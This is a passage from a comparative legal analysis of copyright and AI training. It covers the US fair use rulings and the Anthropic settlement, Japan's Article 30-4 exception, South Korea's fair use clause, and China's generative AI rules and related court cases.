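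Judge Alsup also suggested a stricter rule, that pirating a book otherwise available for sale is "inherently, irredeemably infringing" even if the developer trains on the copy and deletes it at once. According to the extracts in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025), he said he did not need to decide the case on that rule. *Bartz* therefore leaves it uncertain how even Alsup would rule on a developer who did this.

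Chhabria considered the download and the training together because Meta had downloaded the books to train on them. He thought piracy could count against a developer, for example if its downloads helped keep the pirate sites going, but the authors had offered no evidence of this. He did not yet rule on a separate claim that Meta had uploaded books to others, which can happen automatically with the file-sharing software it used.

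Anthropic could have avoided liability under Alsup's reasoning by buying every book, but that might not have been enough under Chhabria's, because his main concern was how the finished model affects authors.

### Three kinds of market harm

The most familiar kind of market harm comes from a direct substitute. Ross advertised its service as a competitor to Westlaw at similar prices, its executives hoped it would replace Westlaw, and some law firms switched. The plaintiffs in the California cases could not point to a similar substitute. Those in *Bartz* did not claim that Claude had given users copies of their books, and experts in *Kadrey* could not get Llama to produce more than about fifty words from any of the plaintiffs' books.

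Chhabria was more interested in *market dilution*, the idea that a model can flood the market with new works that compete with the ones it was trained on without copying them. For example, a reader who buys a machine-written romance may not buy one written by a person. He expected the effect to vary by genre. Generated biographies would probably not hurt sales of Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon Johnson, but they could take most of the readers of an ordinary biography and discourage people from writing new ones. He concluded that training on protected works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

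He nevertheless ruled for Meta, because the authors barely argued dilution and offered no meaningful evidence of it. Meta's expert found no effect on sales of their books. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026), the court said it had to decide on the evidence the parties presented. Because *Kadrey* was not a class action, the decision binds only the thirteen authors.

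Alsup had rejected the same idea, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce competing books. Copyright has never protected authors against competition from original works. Chhabria answered that no pupil can produce thousands of books in an afternoon, and that the fourth factor covers even indirect market effects of the defendant's copying.

Dilution also raises a problem of causation. If Meta had left out one of the plaintiffs' novels, Llama would have written romances just as quickly, so a single author can show almost no harm from the copying of one book. The usual reply is that courts consider what would happen if everyone behaved like the defendant, and a model trained on no protected novels might write noticeably worse fiction. Future plaintiffs will have to pay for experiments to measure how much worse. Their evidence may well be stronger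 than in *Kadrey*, which concerned much weaker models than those now on sale.

The remaining kind of harm is the loss of licence fees. Meta might have paid for the books if it had not used them for free, and it had discussed spending on the order of $100 million on licences. The objection is that this reasoning is circular, as it is under the three-step test, because a developer owes a fee only if training requires permission, which is what the court has to decide. If every unpaid fee counted as harm, the fourth factor would favour the owner in every case, since any user could have paid something.

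Both California judges accepted the objection. Alsup wrote that a market for training licences might develop, but that it "is not one the Copyright Act entitles Authors to exploit" (quoted in Kilpatrick's *GenAI training data*).

Bibas took the opposite view in *Ross*, where he considered it enough that the copying affected a potential market for AI training data (Ballard Spahr, 2025). The Third Circuit agreed that this market counted and found that the market for headnotes as training text "is rapidly developing" (quoted in Mills, 2026, *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*). Thomson Reuters already trained its own AI search tools on the headnotes. The court did not think the lack of licences to other companies disproved the market.

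The best reply to the circularity objection is that courts need not count every imaginable licence fee. In a 1994 case about researchers at the oil company Texaco who photocopied journal articles, the appeals court in New York counted only "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed" markets. Publishers already had a working system for selling photocopying licences, so they had lost real income. News organizations and record companies now sell licences for AI training, so they can make a similar argument.

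This reply reduces the circularity but does not entirely remove it. Some developers buy licences because they are afraid of losing in court, and a deal made for that reason is weak evidence that the law requires a licence. A court would have to separate payments for permission from payments for things the developer could not otherwise get, such as clean files, private archives or a promise not to sue.

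Mills overstates *Ross* by reading it as a rule that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. In its introduction, the court explains the result by saying that Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. Thomson Reuters would have had a strong case on the fourth factor even without the licensing market.

### The Copyright Office's report

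The US Copyright Office, which registers works and advises Congress, published its analysis in May 2025, a few weeks before the two California rulings. It expected some training to qualify as fair use and some not. EconoTimes lists unlawful acquisition, the model's function and deployment, and market effects among the considerations. The Office thought non-commercial research was likely to qualify if the outputs do not reproduce the works. It thought fair use was unlikely to cover companies that copy expressive works from pirate sources to generate competing content when licences are reasonably available. It said that knowingly using pirated copies should count against a developer but not decide the case.

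| Kind of harm | Alsup in *Bartz* | Chhabria in *Kadrey* | Third Circuit in *Ross* | Copyright Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct substitute | Not shown | Not shown | Shown | Counts |
| Market dilution | Rejected | Accepted, but not proved | Not at issue | Accepted |
| Lost licence fees | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted | Counts where licences are available or likely to be |

The Office sided with the owners on both disputed kinds of harm, which no court in these three cases did. Its report is careful and draws on thousands of public comments, but it is not binding, so judges can adopt the reasoning they find persuasive and ignore the rest. The Office released it as a "pre-publication version", and the White House dismissed the head of the Office a day later.

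Other parts of the government have different views. In September 2026, shortly before the ruling, Ross pointed the Third Circuit to a Justice Department statement about AI. Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not support fair use, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. Such statements are not binding either.

### Statutory damages and the Anthropic settlement

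Alsup's ruling favored Anthropic on training but left it facing a trial over the pirated library. In July 2025 he allowed the authors to represent a class of other copyright owners, which made Anthropic's potential costs enormous.

An American copyright owner who registered a work in time with the Copyright Office can claim statutory damages without proving any financial loss. The court awards one sum for each work, however many copies the defendant made. That sum is between $750 and $30,000, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. These rules developed largely in disputes over a few works at a time, and they produce very large totals when a company copies a whole library.

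Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion. The settlement covers about 482,000 works, far fewer than the seven million files, because many files were duplicates and others contained books that nobody had registered in time. The arithmetic is simple:

| | Per work | For 482,000 works |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum statutory damages | $750 | About $360 million |
| Settlement | About $3,100 | $1.5 billion |
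| Ordinary maximum | $30,000 | About $14.5 billion |
| Maximum for wilful infringement | $150,000 | About $72 billion |

Anthropic paid roughly four times the minimum damages and 2% of the maximum. Lawyers' fees come out of the total, and authors often share the rest with their publishers. Mills dates the court's final approval to July 2026, but the article is not wholly reliable. It also seems to suggest that the Third Circuit upheld *Bartz*, a California case that ended in this settlement.

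The owners gave up their claims over what Anthropic did with the listed works up to 25 August 2025, including training, but kept any claims over Claude's answers. Anyone whose book is not on the list can still sue. Anthropic received no licence for future training and had to destroy the pirated files, though not the models it had already trained.

Mills reports that lawyers in later cases already cite the sum per work as a benchmark. It indicates what a company may pay to avoid a trial over pirated copies, but it is a poor guide to what a training licence should cost, because Anthropic paid it after a judge had found the training itself fair. A developer that obtained its books lawfully has less reason to pay such a sum, and one with a larger pirated collection or less money might negotiate a very different amount.

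### Cases still to be decided

*Ross* is the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. The judges emphasized that Ross's system was not generative, since it only returned existing passages. Judge Bibas had made the same point in the decision they affirmed. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, called the technology "a decidedly niche application".

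Lawyers nevertheless expect parties in generative AI cases to test the ruling's reach almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, states its view in the title of Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. The reasoning on licensing helps owners most because it does not depend on what the system generates. The finding of direct competition will help them less against a general-purpose chatbot.

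*Ross* also continues after this ruling, because the appeal concerned only part of the case and the rest returns to the district court. Unless it sought a rehearing or more time, Ross has until 28 December 2026 to ask the Supreme Court to review the ruling. The company is bankrupt and no longer operates, which may affect how far it takes the dispute.

Many of the largest generative AI cases are in New York and California, where *Ross* does not bind the courts. Authors including George R.R. Martin and John Grisham sued OpenAI in September 2023, and *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. The newspaper alleges that the companies' models can reproduce its articles word for word, which would be the kind of evidence the plaintiffs in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* lacked. On 5 November 2026, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) still described the fair use question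 as unsettled.

Some plaintiffs are trying to avoid the fair use question with new claims. Mills reports that on 19 October 2026 Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic, alleging that it had scraped their sites in breach of their terms and circumvented technical protection. American law treats circumvention as a separate violation from copying. If the publishers prove circumvention, they may be able to win damages even if the training was fair use.

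## Japan's training exception and South Korea's fair use clause

Japan considered an American-style fair use clause but chose a set of narrower exceptions instead. A government advisory body preferred these in April 2017 because it expected them to balance clarity and flexibility better, according to the Cultural Council's *AI と著作権に関する考え方について* (2024), Japan's official guidance on AI and copyright. Parliament adopted the exceptions in May 2018. South Korea had added a fair use clause to its Copyright Act in 2011 to implement a free trade agreement with the United States. Developers in Japan can therefore read a rule about data analysis in the statute, while developers in South Korea have to predict how a judge will weigh four factors.

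### Article 30-4, clause by clause

Japan's rule on training is Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, in force since January 2019. Ueno, in *'General Understanding' on AI and Copyright in Japan*, quotes an English translation. Tatsuhiro Ueno is a law professor at Waseda University who helped to write the 2024 guidance. The article has four elements:

1. Anyone may exploit a work "in any way".
2. The purpose must not be to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments that the work expresses, or to let somebody else enjoy them (non-enjoyment use).
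3. The use must stay within what is necessary.
4. The exception does not apply if the use would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner", given the nature or purpose of the work or the circumstances. This is the proviso.

The words "in any way" make the article broader than the EU's exceptions, which cover only copying. According to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026*, a guide by the Tokyo law firm Abe, Ikubo & Katayama, a developer may also adapt works, for example by annotating them, and pass a finished dataset to other companies for analysis. LAION published links to images, but under Japanese law it could have shared the images themselves for analysis.

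The non-enjoyment condition rests on the view that people pay for a work to enjoy it, so someone who copies a novel for a purpose other than reading it does not normally cost the author a sale. Standard examples of non-enjoyment uses include taking software apart to see how it works and copying a painting to test a new camera. The article itself lists data analysis, which it defines as extracting, comparing, classifying or otherwise statistically analysing elements of a large number of works.

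The Cultural Council considers that Article 30-4 does not apply if a developer has any enjoyment purpose, even alongside a genuine analysis. Only enjoyment of the copied works counts, so the exception still covers a developer who wants to enjoy the new pictures the model makes. Some Japanese scholars object that the statute names data analysis as a non-enjoyment use, so every analysis must qualify. Ueno finds the Council's reading understandable because a separate provision, Article 47-5, deals with services that analyse works and then display small parts of them. Article 47-5 would be much less necessary if Article 30-4 already covered copying for such displays.

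The requirement to copy only what is necessary hardly restricts developers. Deep learning needs a great deal of data, and the Cultural Council does not consider copying excessive just because the volume is very large.

### Why there is no opt-out

Japan was the first country to introduce a copyright exception for data analysis, in 2009, according to Ueno, who has called Japan a "Paradise for Machine learning". Copyright owners cannot opt out of that exception or its successor, Article 30-4, which also does not require lawful access to the works.

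The exception has no opt-out because it rests on the premise that analysis does not normally harm copyright owners, so letting them refuse would protect nothing. The Cultural Council adds that exceptions exist to let people use works without permission, and it concludes that an owner's objection alone cannot take a work outside the article. A website's terms may still bind a developer who agreed to them, but Chambers treats that as a matter of contract, not copyright.

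This reasoning was stronger in 2018 than it is now. Few publishers sold text for training then, so copying an article for analysis rarely replaced a sale. A newspaper that licenses its archive to AI companies loses a possible sale when a developer copies the archive for free. Under Japanese law, the newspaper has to rely on the proviso.

### The 2024 guidance on hard cases

The Agency for Cultural Affairs, which is responsible for copyright, wanted to clarify these rules without waiting for the courts. According to the Japan Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection of AI-Generated Material and Recent Topics in Japan*, the rapid spread of generative AI had raised concern about how existing law applied. A subcommittee of the Cultural Council met seven times from July 2023, received 24,938 public comments and published its guidance on 15 March 2024.

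The exception normally applies to general pre-training, in which a developer trains a new model on a broad collection of works, because this counts as data analysis. An occasional answer that repeats a training text does not prove that the developer wanted to reproduce it. If such answers are remarkably frequent, a court may treat this as one sign of an enjoyment purpose, unless users provoked them. Ueno says the subcommittee added the word "remarkably" after he warned that developers might otherwise feel forced to prevent any frequent repetition.

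The exception is harder to apply to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller collection. Suppose a company fine-tunes an image generator on 200 pictures by one illustrator. If the company wants the model to reproduce all or part of those pictures, it has an enjoyment purpose and needs a licence. If it wants the model to imitate only her style, the exception can apply, because style is generally an idea that anyone may use. But the Cultural Council points out that a small group of works by one person may share protected expression as well as a style. A company that intends to generate that shared expression also needs a licence.

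The subcommittee disagreed about whether the proviso could protect the illustrator from losing customers to imitations of her style. Most members thought it could not, since copyright does not protect style. Others replied that the proviso refers to the owner's "interests", which may cover more than losses from infringement. This is close to the American dispute over market dilution. Ueno sides with the majority, partly because Article 30-4 plainly allows a company to take apart a rival's program and learn from its unprotected ideas, even though the rival may lose business. The comparison is persuasive, but the proviso adds more to existing law under the minority's reading. If only infringing outputs could cause unreasonable harm, ordinary infringement law would already deal with much of that harm.

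Nobody on the subcommittee disputed that the proviso covers copying a database sold for data analysis, because the people who want to analyse it are its customers. The Cultural Council also applies the proviso to some indirect copying. If a publisher sells access to an organized database through an API, which lets programs fetch data, a developer who collects the same material from the public website without paying may lose the exception.

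This helps publishers less than it seems to. According to Ueno, the database must show creativity in its selection or arrangement and be ready for data analysis, and the developer must have copied enough to reproduce that creative selection. Even then, the developer infringes only the copyright in the database, not in the individual articles, so a freelance journalist who owns an article but not the database gains nothing. Ueno criticizes the Agency for Cultural Affairs' follow-up checklist from July 2024, *AIと著作権に関するチェックリスト＆ガイダンス*, for giving the impression that owners who offer their works as a training dataset can prevent unauthorized training on those works.

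Technical blocks matter mainly as evidence that a publisher plans to sell a database for analysis. A developer who ignores robots.txt or gets around a password does not automatically lose the exception. But a publisher that blocks AI crawlers and has sold data for analysis before probably plans to do so again. The Cultural Council considers that large-scale collection despite such a block may harm the database's future market and fall within the proviso. Blocking several of the main AI crawlers can support the inference that a sale is planned, even if the publisher does not block them all. Some Council members rejected even this limited protection. The rule favours large publishers, since a photographer who blocks crawlers but has no data business gets little from it.

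The guidance is weakest on pirate sites. The Cultural Council tells developers to avoid collecting data from sites they know host pirated copies, but it does not conclude that such copying is always unlawful. It explains that often only the copyright owner can tell whether a copy is infringing, and that infringing copies range from whole manga series to social media posts that quote too much. These are good reasons to excuse only developers who did not know the copies were pirated. The main consequence for those who knew is that a court is more likely to hold them responsible if the finished model produces infringing answers. Some council members thought that knowingly using pirated copies should also make the proviso more likely to apply.

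A Japanese court might therefore not share Judge Alsup's view of Anthropic's pirated library. The financial risk would also be lower because Japan has no statutory damages, according to Chambers.

### Whether developers may train on anything

Some accounts of Article 30-4 leave out its limits. Privacy World (2024) described it as giving broad rights to use copyrighted works for any type of information analysis. In *Japan's Text and Data Mining (TDM) Copyright Exception for AI Training*, Stephens (2024) blamed the article for much of the misinformation about Japan's position, but conceded that it does not expressly exclude pirated material.

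Japan's exception lets developers pre-train general models on almost any public web page. It does not cover fine-tuning a model to reproduce particular works, or copying a database that is sold for analysis. Officials disapprove of pirate sites, but training on pirated copies is less restricted than that disapproval suggests, because neither the statute nor the guidance requires lawful access.

The guidance does not bind the courts, so it cannot settle these questions. The Cultural Council planned to review it as judgments accumulated, but in September 2026 Chambers still described the March 2024 text as the primary standard for practitioners. Japanese newspapers' lawsuits over AI search answers may produce the first rulings on the proviso. Chambers says it is still unclear whether the proviso can cover copying freely available news articles for training.

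The government has since added voluntary rules in the Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency*, which dates from August 2026. AI businesses that accept the code should disclose whether they respect paywalls and robots.txt and avoid pirate sites, or explain why not. A company can therefore comply by explaining why it ignores robots.txt. A rights holder preparing legal action can ask whether the training data contain particular web addresses. The code applies to foreign companies whose services are available in Japan, but the Cabinet Office will not check what companies declare.

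Some experts want binding rules. At a government study group in November 2025, one participant proposed adding a limited training opt-out to the Copyright Act, with a duty to respect paywalls and robots.txt similar to the duty search engines have. The Cabinet Office's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第９回）議事要旨* (2025) also records a call to examine training on pirated copies. These were individual opinions, not government policy. Japan's general AI law, the AI Promotion Act, has no copyright provisions. The government plans to add penalties to it, according to the headline of *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026), published on 27 November.

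Licensing has also begun on a small scale. The Japan Copyright Office reports that 43 organizations have joined private talks between copyright owners and AI businesses, and that one of them, the Japan Academic Association for Copyright Clearance, now offers licences for AI uses.

### South Korea's fair use clause

Article 35-5 of the South Korean Copyright Act begins with the last two steps of the three-step test, which concern normal exploitation of the work and the author's legitimate interests. Courts apply these steps by considering four factors that closely follow those in American fair use law.

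In 2016 South Korea's legislature removed two parts of the fair use clause, a list of example purposes, such as news reporting and research, and a reference to whether the use was for profit. Both changes make it easier for a commercial developer to invoke the clause. However, the clause's opening test gives copyright owners an argument that does not appear in the text of the American statute. If news publishers normally sell training licences, they can say that unlicensed training conflicts with the normal exploitation of their articles. A developer can object, as in the United States, that this reasoning is circular.

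South Korean courts have much less experience with fair use than American ones. In July 2024 the Supreme Court rejected the fair use defence of a public examination institute that had posted old examination papers containing literary works on its website. The case shows that a public purpose is not enough to make a use fair, but it is a weak guide to how courts would treat AI training, because the institute displayed the works for people to read.

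### Attempts to make the rule clearer

In January 2021 Do Jong-hwan, a member of the National Assembly, introduced a bill to fully revise the Copyright Act and add a specific TDM exception. Like the Japanese rule, the exception would have let developers copy works for automated analysis if the purpose was not to enjoy them. Like the European rules, it required lawful access. The bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024, leaving developers to rely on Article 35-5.

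South Korea's Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism has tried to reduce the uncertainty through guidance, which does not bind courts. In its December 2023 guide to generative AI and copyright, the ministry advised developers to obtain permission and pay appropriate compensation before using works for training. In December 2025 it presented a draft guide on how the four fair use factors apply to training. This change helps developers because, by explaining when training may be fair, the ministry accepts that some unlicensed training can be.

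Also in December 2025, the presidential National AI Strategy Committee proposed letting developers use works first and pay for them later. This would resemble a statutory licence, in which the law permits a use and requires payment for it. Developers would no longer have to find and negotiate with millions of owners before training. Owners would be paid, which neither Article 30-4 nor a successful fair use defence requires, but they could no longer refuse or set their own price. Creators' organizations opposed the plan for this reason. Any such scheme would also need a way to determine which works a developer used and how much each was worth, which is difficult when a model is trained on billions of pages. The proposal did not itself change the Copyright Act.

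### What the AI Basic Act requires

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and to label its output. It also sets safety requirements for the most powerful models and for "high-impact" systems, such as those used in health care or hiring. Large foreign providers must appoint a representative in the country.

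Unlike the EU's AI Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act does not require developers to have a copyright policy, respect opt-outs or publish a summary of their training content. Its closest provision requires operators of high-impact systems to be ready to explain, as far as is technically possible, the system's results and the general nature of its training data. A newspaper could rarely tell from such an overview whether a developer had copied its articles. A company that trains unlawfully on protected works risks a copyright claim, but the Act adds no separate penalty for the infringement.

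### The broadcasters' case against Naver

South Korea's three main terrestrial broadcasters, KBS, MBC and SBS, sued the internet company Naver in the Seoul Central District Court in January 2025. They allege that Naver trained its HyperCLOVA language models on their news content without permission, and they want damages and an order for Naver to stop. The court held its first hearing in September 2025.

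The case could test whether Article 35-5 covers generative AI training, but the judges may be able to decide it on other grounds. Naver distributes the broadcasters' news on its portal, so its contracts with them may affect what it was allowed to do with the articles. The broadcasters also have to show which works Naver copied.

They have added a claim for unfair competition, which could succeed even if the copyright claim fails. In 2022, the Supreme Court acquitted staff of a hotel-booking company of criminal charges over the automated copying of a competitor's listings. Civil courts still ordered the company to pay one billion won, then about $750,000, for unfairly exploiting what its competitor had built. News organizations can argue that their archives also took years of investment. Naver can reply that a language model does not replace a news service as directly as one list of hotels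 replaces another.

### A publisher that objects

Suppose a company trains a general language model on news articles that anyone can read for free, although the publisher's website forbids AI training.

| Situation | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher objects only in its website terms | The exception still applies, though the company may be liable in contract if it agreed to the terms | The objection does not decide the case, but a judge may consider it |
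| The company ignores a block on AI crawlers | The block matters if it points to a present or future database for analysis | The block may weigh against fair use or support a claim for unfair competition |
| The publisher sells its archive for AI training | The proviso may protect the database as a whole, but not each article | Lost licence fees may count as harm to the market for the articles |
| The dispute reaches court | The company shows a non-enjoyment purpose, then the publisher argues unreasonable harm | The company has to justify its copying as fair use |

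If the publisher has nothing for sale, the company is likely to win in Japan. In South Korea, the company could reasonably argue that training serves a new purpose, but no established line of cases supports this. The publisher's position is stronger in both countries if it already has a licensing business, and more so in South Korea, where it can rely on the copyright in each article it owns.

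## China: a duty to use lawful data, checked by the regulator

A publisher that objects to training in Japan or South Korea has to take the developer to court, but in China many developers also have to answer to a regulator before they offer a model to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other government bodies issued the rules in July 2023 as the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Measures forbid providers to infringe copyright in training, but what counts as infringement depends on the Copyright Law, which does not mention AI.

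### Who has to comply

Article 4 requires everyone who provides or uses a generative AI service to respect intellectual property rights. Article 7 applies this duty to training. Providers must use "data and foundational models that have lawful sources" and must not infringe intellectual property rights that others lawfully hold (AGORA's translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). These conditions are separate, so a developer that buys a novel as an e-book has a lawful source but may still infringe copyright by copying the novel for training. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thought the vague wording on intellectual property was probably intentional (*China Issues Generative AI Regulations*, 2023).

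The Measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, including services that reach users through an API. Companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public are exempt. The Measures therefore do not cover a bank's internal assistant or a Chinese model sold only abroad, but the Copyright Law still governs any copying their developers do in China.

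A foreign company that offers a chatbot to the mainland public must comply with the Measures no matter where it trained the model. If it does not, Article 20 lets the CAC ask other authorities to take "technical measures", which in practice means blocking the service. Like the EU's AI Act, the Measures are a market-access rule. They leave open whether Chinese law or the law of the place of training governs whether a foreign developer's copying was infringement. A developer can avoid that question by offering a separate model in China.

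### From data collection to launch

Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people, which plainly includes general chatbots. The details are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025 and translated in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The "T" means that the standard is recommended and not compulsory in itself, but officials use it in the filing process. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and other developers helped to draft it.

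A provider goes through roughly these steps:

1. It takes a random sample from each proposed source, such as a website or dataset, and rejects the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy".
2. It collects the data, records where they came from and samples each source again, with the same limit.
3. It filters all the data, adopts rules on intellectual property and names a person responsible for them.
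4. It assesses the data, the model's answers and its safety measures against the standard.
5. It files with the authorities and submits its assessment report. They can ask for more information and test the service.
6. After launch, it handles complaints, repeats the assessment after important updates and cooperates with inspections, in which officials may ask about the sources of the training data.

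"Illegal and unhealthy" content mostly means political, violent or discriminatory material, but it also includes material that infringes intellectual property. Read literally, the 5% limit rules out a shadow library, where most files are infringing copies, but not a newspaper's website, because the newspaper published its articles lawfully. The provider needs different documents for each type of source, and the standard suggests how an assessor should check them.

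| Source | What the provider needs | What the assessor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Open datasets | Compliance with the open-source licence, or separate authorization | At least 10% of the datasets |
| Data the provider collects itself | Collection records, and no data that others have expressly forbidden it to collect | Records for at least 1,000 items, and 100 items for forbidden data |
| Purchased data | A valid contract, with the seller's commitments and evidence on source, quality and safety | At least 10% of the transactions |
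| Users' input | Records of the users' authorization | At least 10% of the input, or at least 1,000 items |

The rule on forbidden data gives website owners an opt-out that the Copyright Law does not contain. The standard's examples for websites are all technical restrictions, such as robots.txt, but an objection in a website's terms may also count, since the rule covers anything that others have "expressly declared" off limits. This opt-out is stronger than the European one in one respect, because the standard makes no exception for research once a provider uses the data in a public service.

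The check is fairly weak, even though an assessor who finds even one forbidden item among the 100 should mark the provider as non-compliant. If 1% of a collection came from sites that forbid crawling, a random sample of 100 items would miss all of it about 37% of the time. If the share were 0.1%, which is ten million pages in a collection of ten billion, the sample would miss all of it about 90% of the time.

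For copyright, the assessor mainly checks the provider's procedures by reading its intellectual property rules, interviewing the person responsible, putting test questions to the service and confirming that users can find a channel for complaints. The provider should also have logs of updates it has made to its rules in response to complaints. The assessor does not have to pick out articles and ask for the licences. The copyright clause itself only repeats the ban on infringement, although CSET describes the standard as including procedures to keep copyrighted works out of training data unless the developer has explicit permission. A developer that believes training is fair use can therefore claim to comply without any licences.

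A provider that breaks the Measures faces penalties under other laws, such as the Data Security Law. If those laws set no penalty, regulators can issue a warning, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. Authors can complain to the provider or the regulator, but to get compensation they must bring a claim under another law, usually the Copyright Law.

### Whether the Copyright Law allows training

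Article 24 of the Copyright Law lists twelve specific uses that need neither permission nor payment. The list includes personal study, quotation and news reporting, but not text and data mining or AI training. A thirteenth item allows other uses only if a law or an administrative regulation provides for them. The Interim Measures rank below both, so the CAC could not have used them to create an exception for training. All these uses must also satisfy the last two steps of the three-step test.

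Some lawyers try to fit training into the existing list of exceptions. The exception for personal study suits the comparison between training and human learning, but it is hard to apply to a company building a commercial product. Another exception lets teachers and researchers copy a small quantity of published work, which does not cover a collection of billions of pages.

A 2011 policy document from the Supreme People's Court is more helpful to developers. It lets courts find fair use in special cases where technological innovation and commercial development require it, after weighing four factors much like the American ones. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property 2026*, draw from recent judgments a similar principle that training may be fair use if it is transformative, takes a reasonable quantity and does not harm the legitimate market for the works. But when lawmakers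 revised Article 24 in 2020, they added the thirteenth item in its restricted form, which is hard to reconcile with a general power for judges to create exceptions.

The Supreme People's Court issued its first guidance to lower courts on AI disputes on 7 September 2026, but included no rule on unlicensed training. Li Jian, the head of one of its intellectual property divisions, explained that the drafters had disagreed too much about the issue, as Liu (2026) reports in *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*.

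Yicai's *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* (2026) summarizes the disagreement, drawing on a commentary by the court's officials. One side argued that training resembles human learning, does not affect the normal use of works and does not usually reproduce them. It added that developers could not afford to negotiate with so many scattered owners. The other side replied that models sometimes reproduce works or compete with them, that commercial and non-commercial training may deserve different treatment, and that the Copyright Law and its supporting regulations leave no room for an exception. This last objection is the hardest to answer in court, because the cost of negotiating millions of licences is a good reason for the legislature to write an exception but does not show that the law already contains one.

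The court did decide a similar question about personal information. Under Article 6 of the guidance, reproduced in the Supreme People's Court's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), developers may generally train on lawfully public personal information, within reasonable limits, unless the person has clearly refused. Uses with a major effect on the person still need consent. The judges could have proposed a similar opt-out system for copyright if they had agreed on it.

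### The Ultraman and Medusa cases

The best-known Chinese judgments concern images of cartoon characters. In all three cases below, the rights owner sued a company that let the public generate images. None of the cases involved a developer that had trained a general model on millions of works.

| | Guangzhou | Hangzhou | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | Ultraman, a Japanese superhero | Ultraman | Medusa, from a Chinese animated series |
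| First judgment | February 2024 | September 2024 | November 2025 |
| Appeal | None reported | Upheld, December 2024 | Upheld, reported in May 2026 |
| Who trained the model, or added to it | Another company, according to the defendant | The platform's users | A user, whom the owner also sued |
| Was the company liable? | Yes, for direct infringement | Yes, for contributing to users' infringement | No |
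| Payment by the company | 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) | 30,000 yuan (about $4,200) | None |

The Guangzhou Internet Court decided the first case one month and three days after the owner filed it, according to Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement*. The owner had asked the defendant's website for pictures of Ultraman and received close imitations. The defendant argued that it had obtained the model from a third party and had blocked some Ultraman keywords, as The Fashion Law's *Chinese Court Takes on First Copyright Case Against Generative AI Platform* reports.

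The court still held the company liable, finding that it had no complaints channel, had not warned users about infringement and had not clearly labelled the pictures as AI-generated. These precautions come largely from the Interim Measures and related rules, so a court can use the regulator's requirements to judge whether a company took enough care in a private dispute. The court also required the company to improve its filters until ordinary requests for Ultraman no longer produced infringing pictures, but refused to order it to remove Ultraman from the training data because the company had not trained the model.

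The Hangzhou platform let users upload pictures and train a *LoRA* model, a small set of extra weights that steers an existing image generator towards a particular subject. According to China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court*, users had made LoRA models of Ultraman, and the platform displayed Ultraman pictures on its homepage under "Recommendations" and "IP Works". The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that the owner claimed 300,000 yuan and was awarded 30,000. The platform presented itself as a neutral host of other people's models, but the judges found that it should have known about the infringement and had done too little to prevent it. According to Mondaq's *Landmark Ruling on AI Generated Content and Copyright Infringement in China*, the judges ordered the platform to remove the infringing pictures and models but refused to make it delete all Ultraman data.

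The Hangzhou judges also discussed training in general. They favoured a lenient standard for collecting data and training, to encourage innovation, and a stricter one for generating and using the results. *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co. Ltd. v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology*, a comment on the case by the law firm CMS, calls this the first Chinese judgment to accept training as fair use. That overstates the ruling somewhat, because the platform was liable for hosting and promoting its users' models, so the judges did not have to decide whether a company may train a general model without permission. Li and colleagues say more cautiously that training may be fair use under certain conditions.

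The Shanghai case comes closer to a ruling on training. A user surnamed Li, acting for commercial purposes, took images from the animated series, trained LoRA models of Medusa and published them on a platform. The Jinshan District People's Court found that Li had reproduced the character's original expression while extracting the images and throughout the training, publication and use of the model, according to HLC's *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company*. The platform was not liable because it had a complaints channel, its user agreement covered intellectual property, and nothing showed that it was at fault. MLex's *Chinese court upholds copyright-infringement finding in AI model-training case* (2026) reports that both results were upheld on appeal.

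Courts could follow the Shanghai judgment and still be lenient towards general training. Li copied pictures of one character so that the model would reproduce that character, whereas the developer of a general model can argue that it has no such aim. Japan's official guidance draws the same distinction. But the judges found that copying during training can infringe the reproduction right, so Chinese developers cannot assume that only a model's output can infringe copyright.

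A dispute in Beijing might test general training more directly. Four illustrators sued companies connected with the social media platform Xiaohongshu, alleging that the image generator Trik had been trained on their drawings without permission. The Beijing Internet Court heard the case in June 2024 but had apparently not published a judgment by early December 2026.

### How strictly China applies the duty

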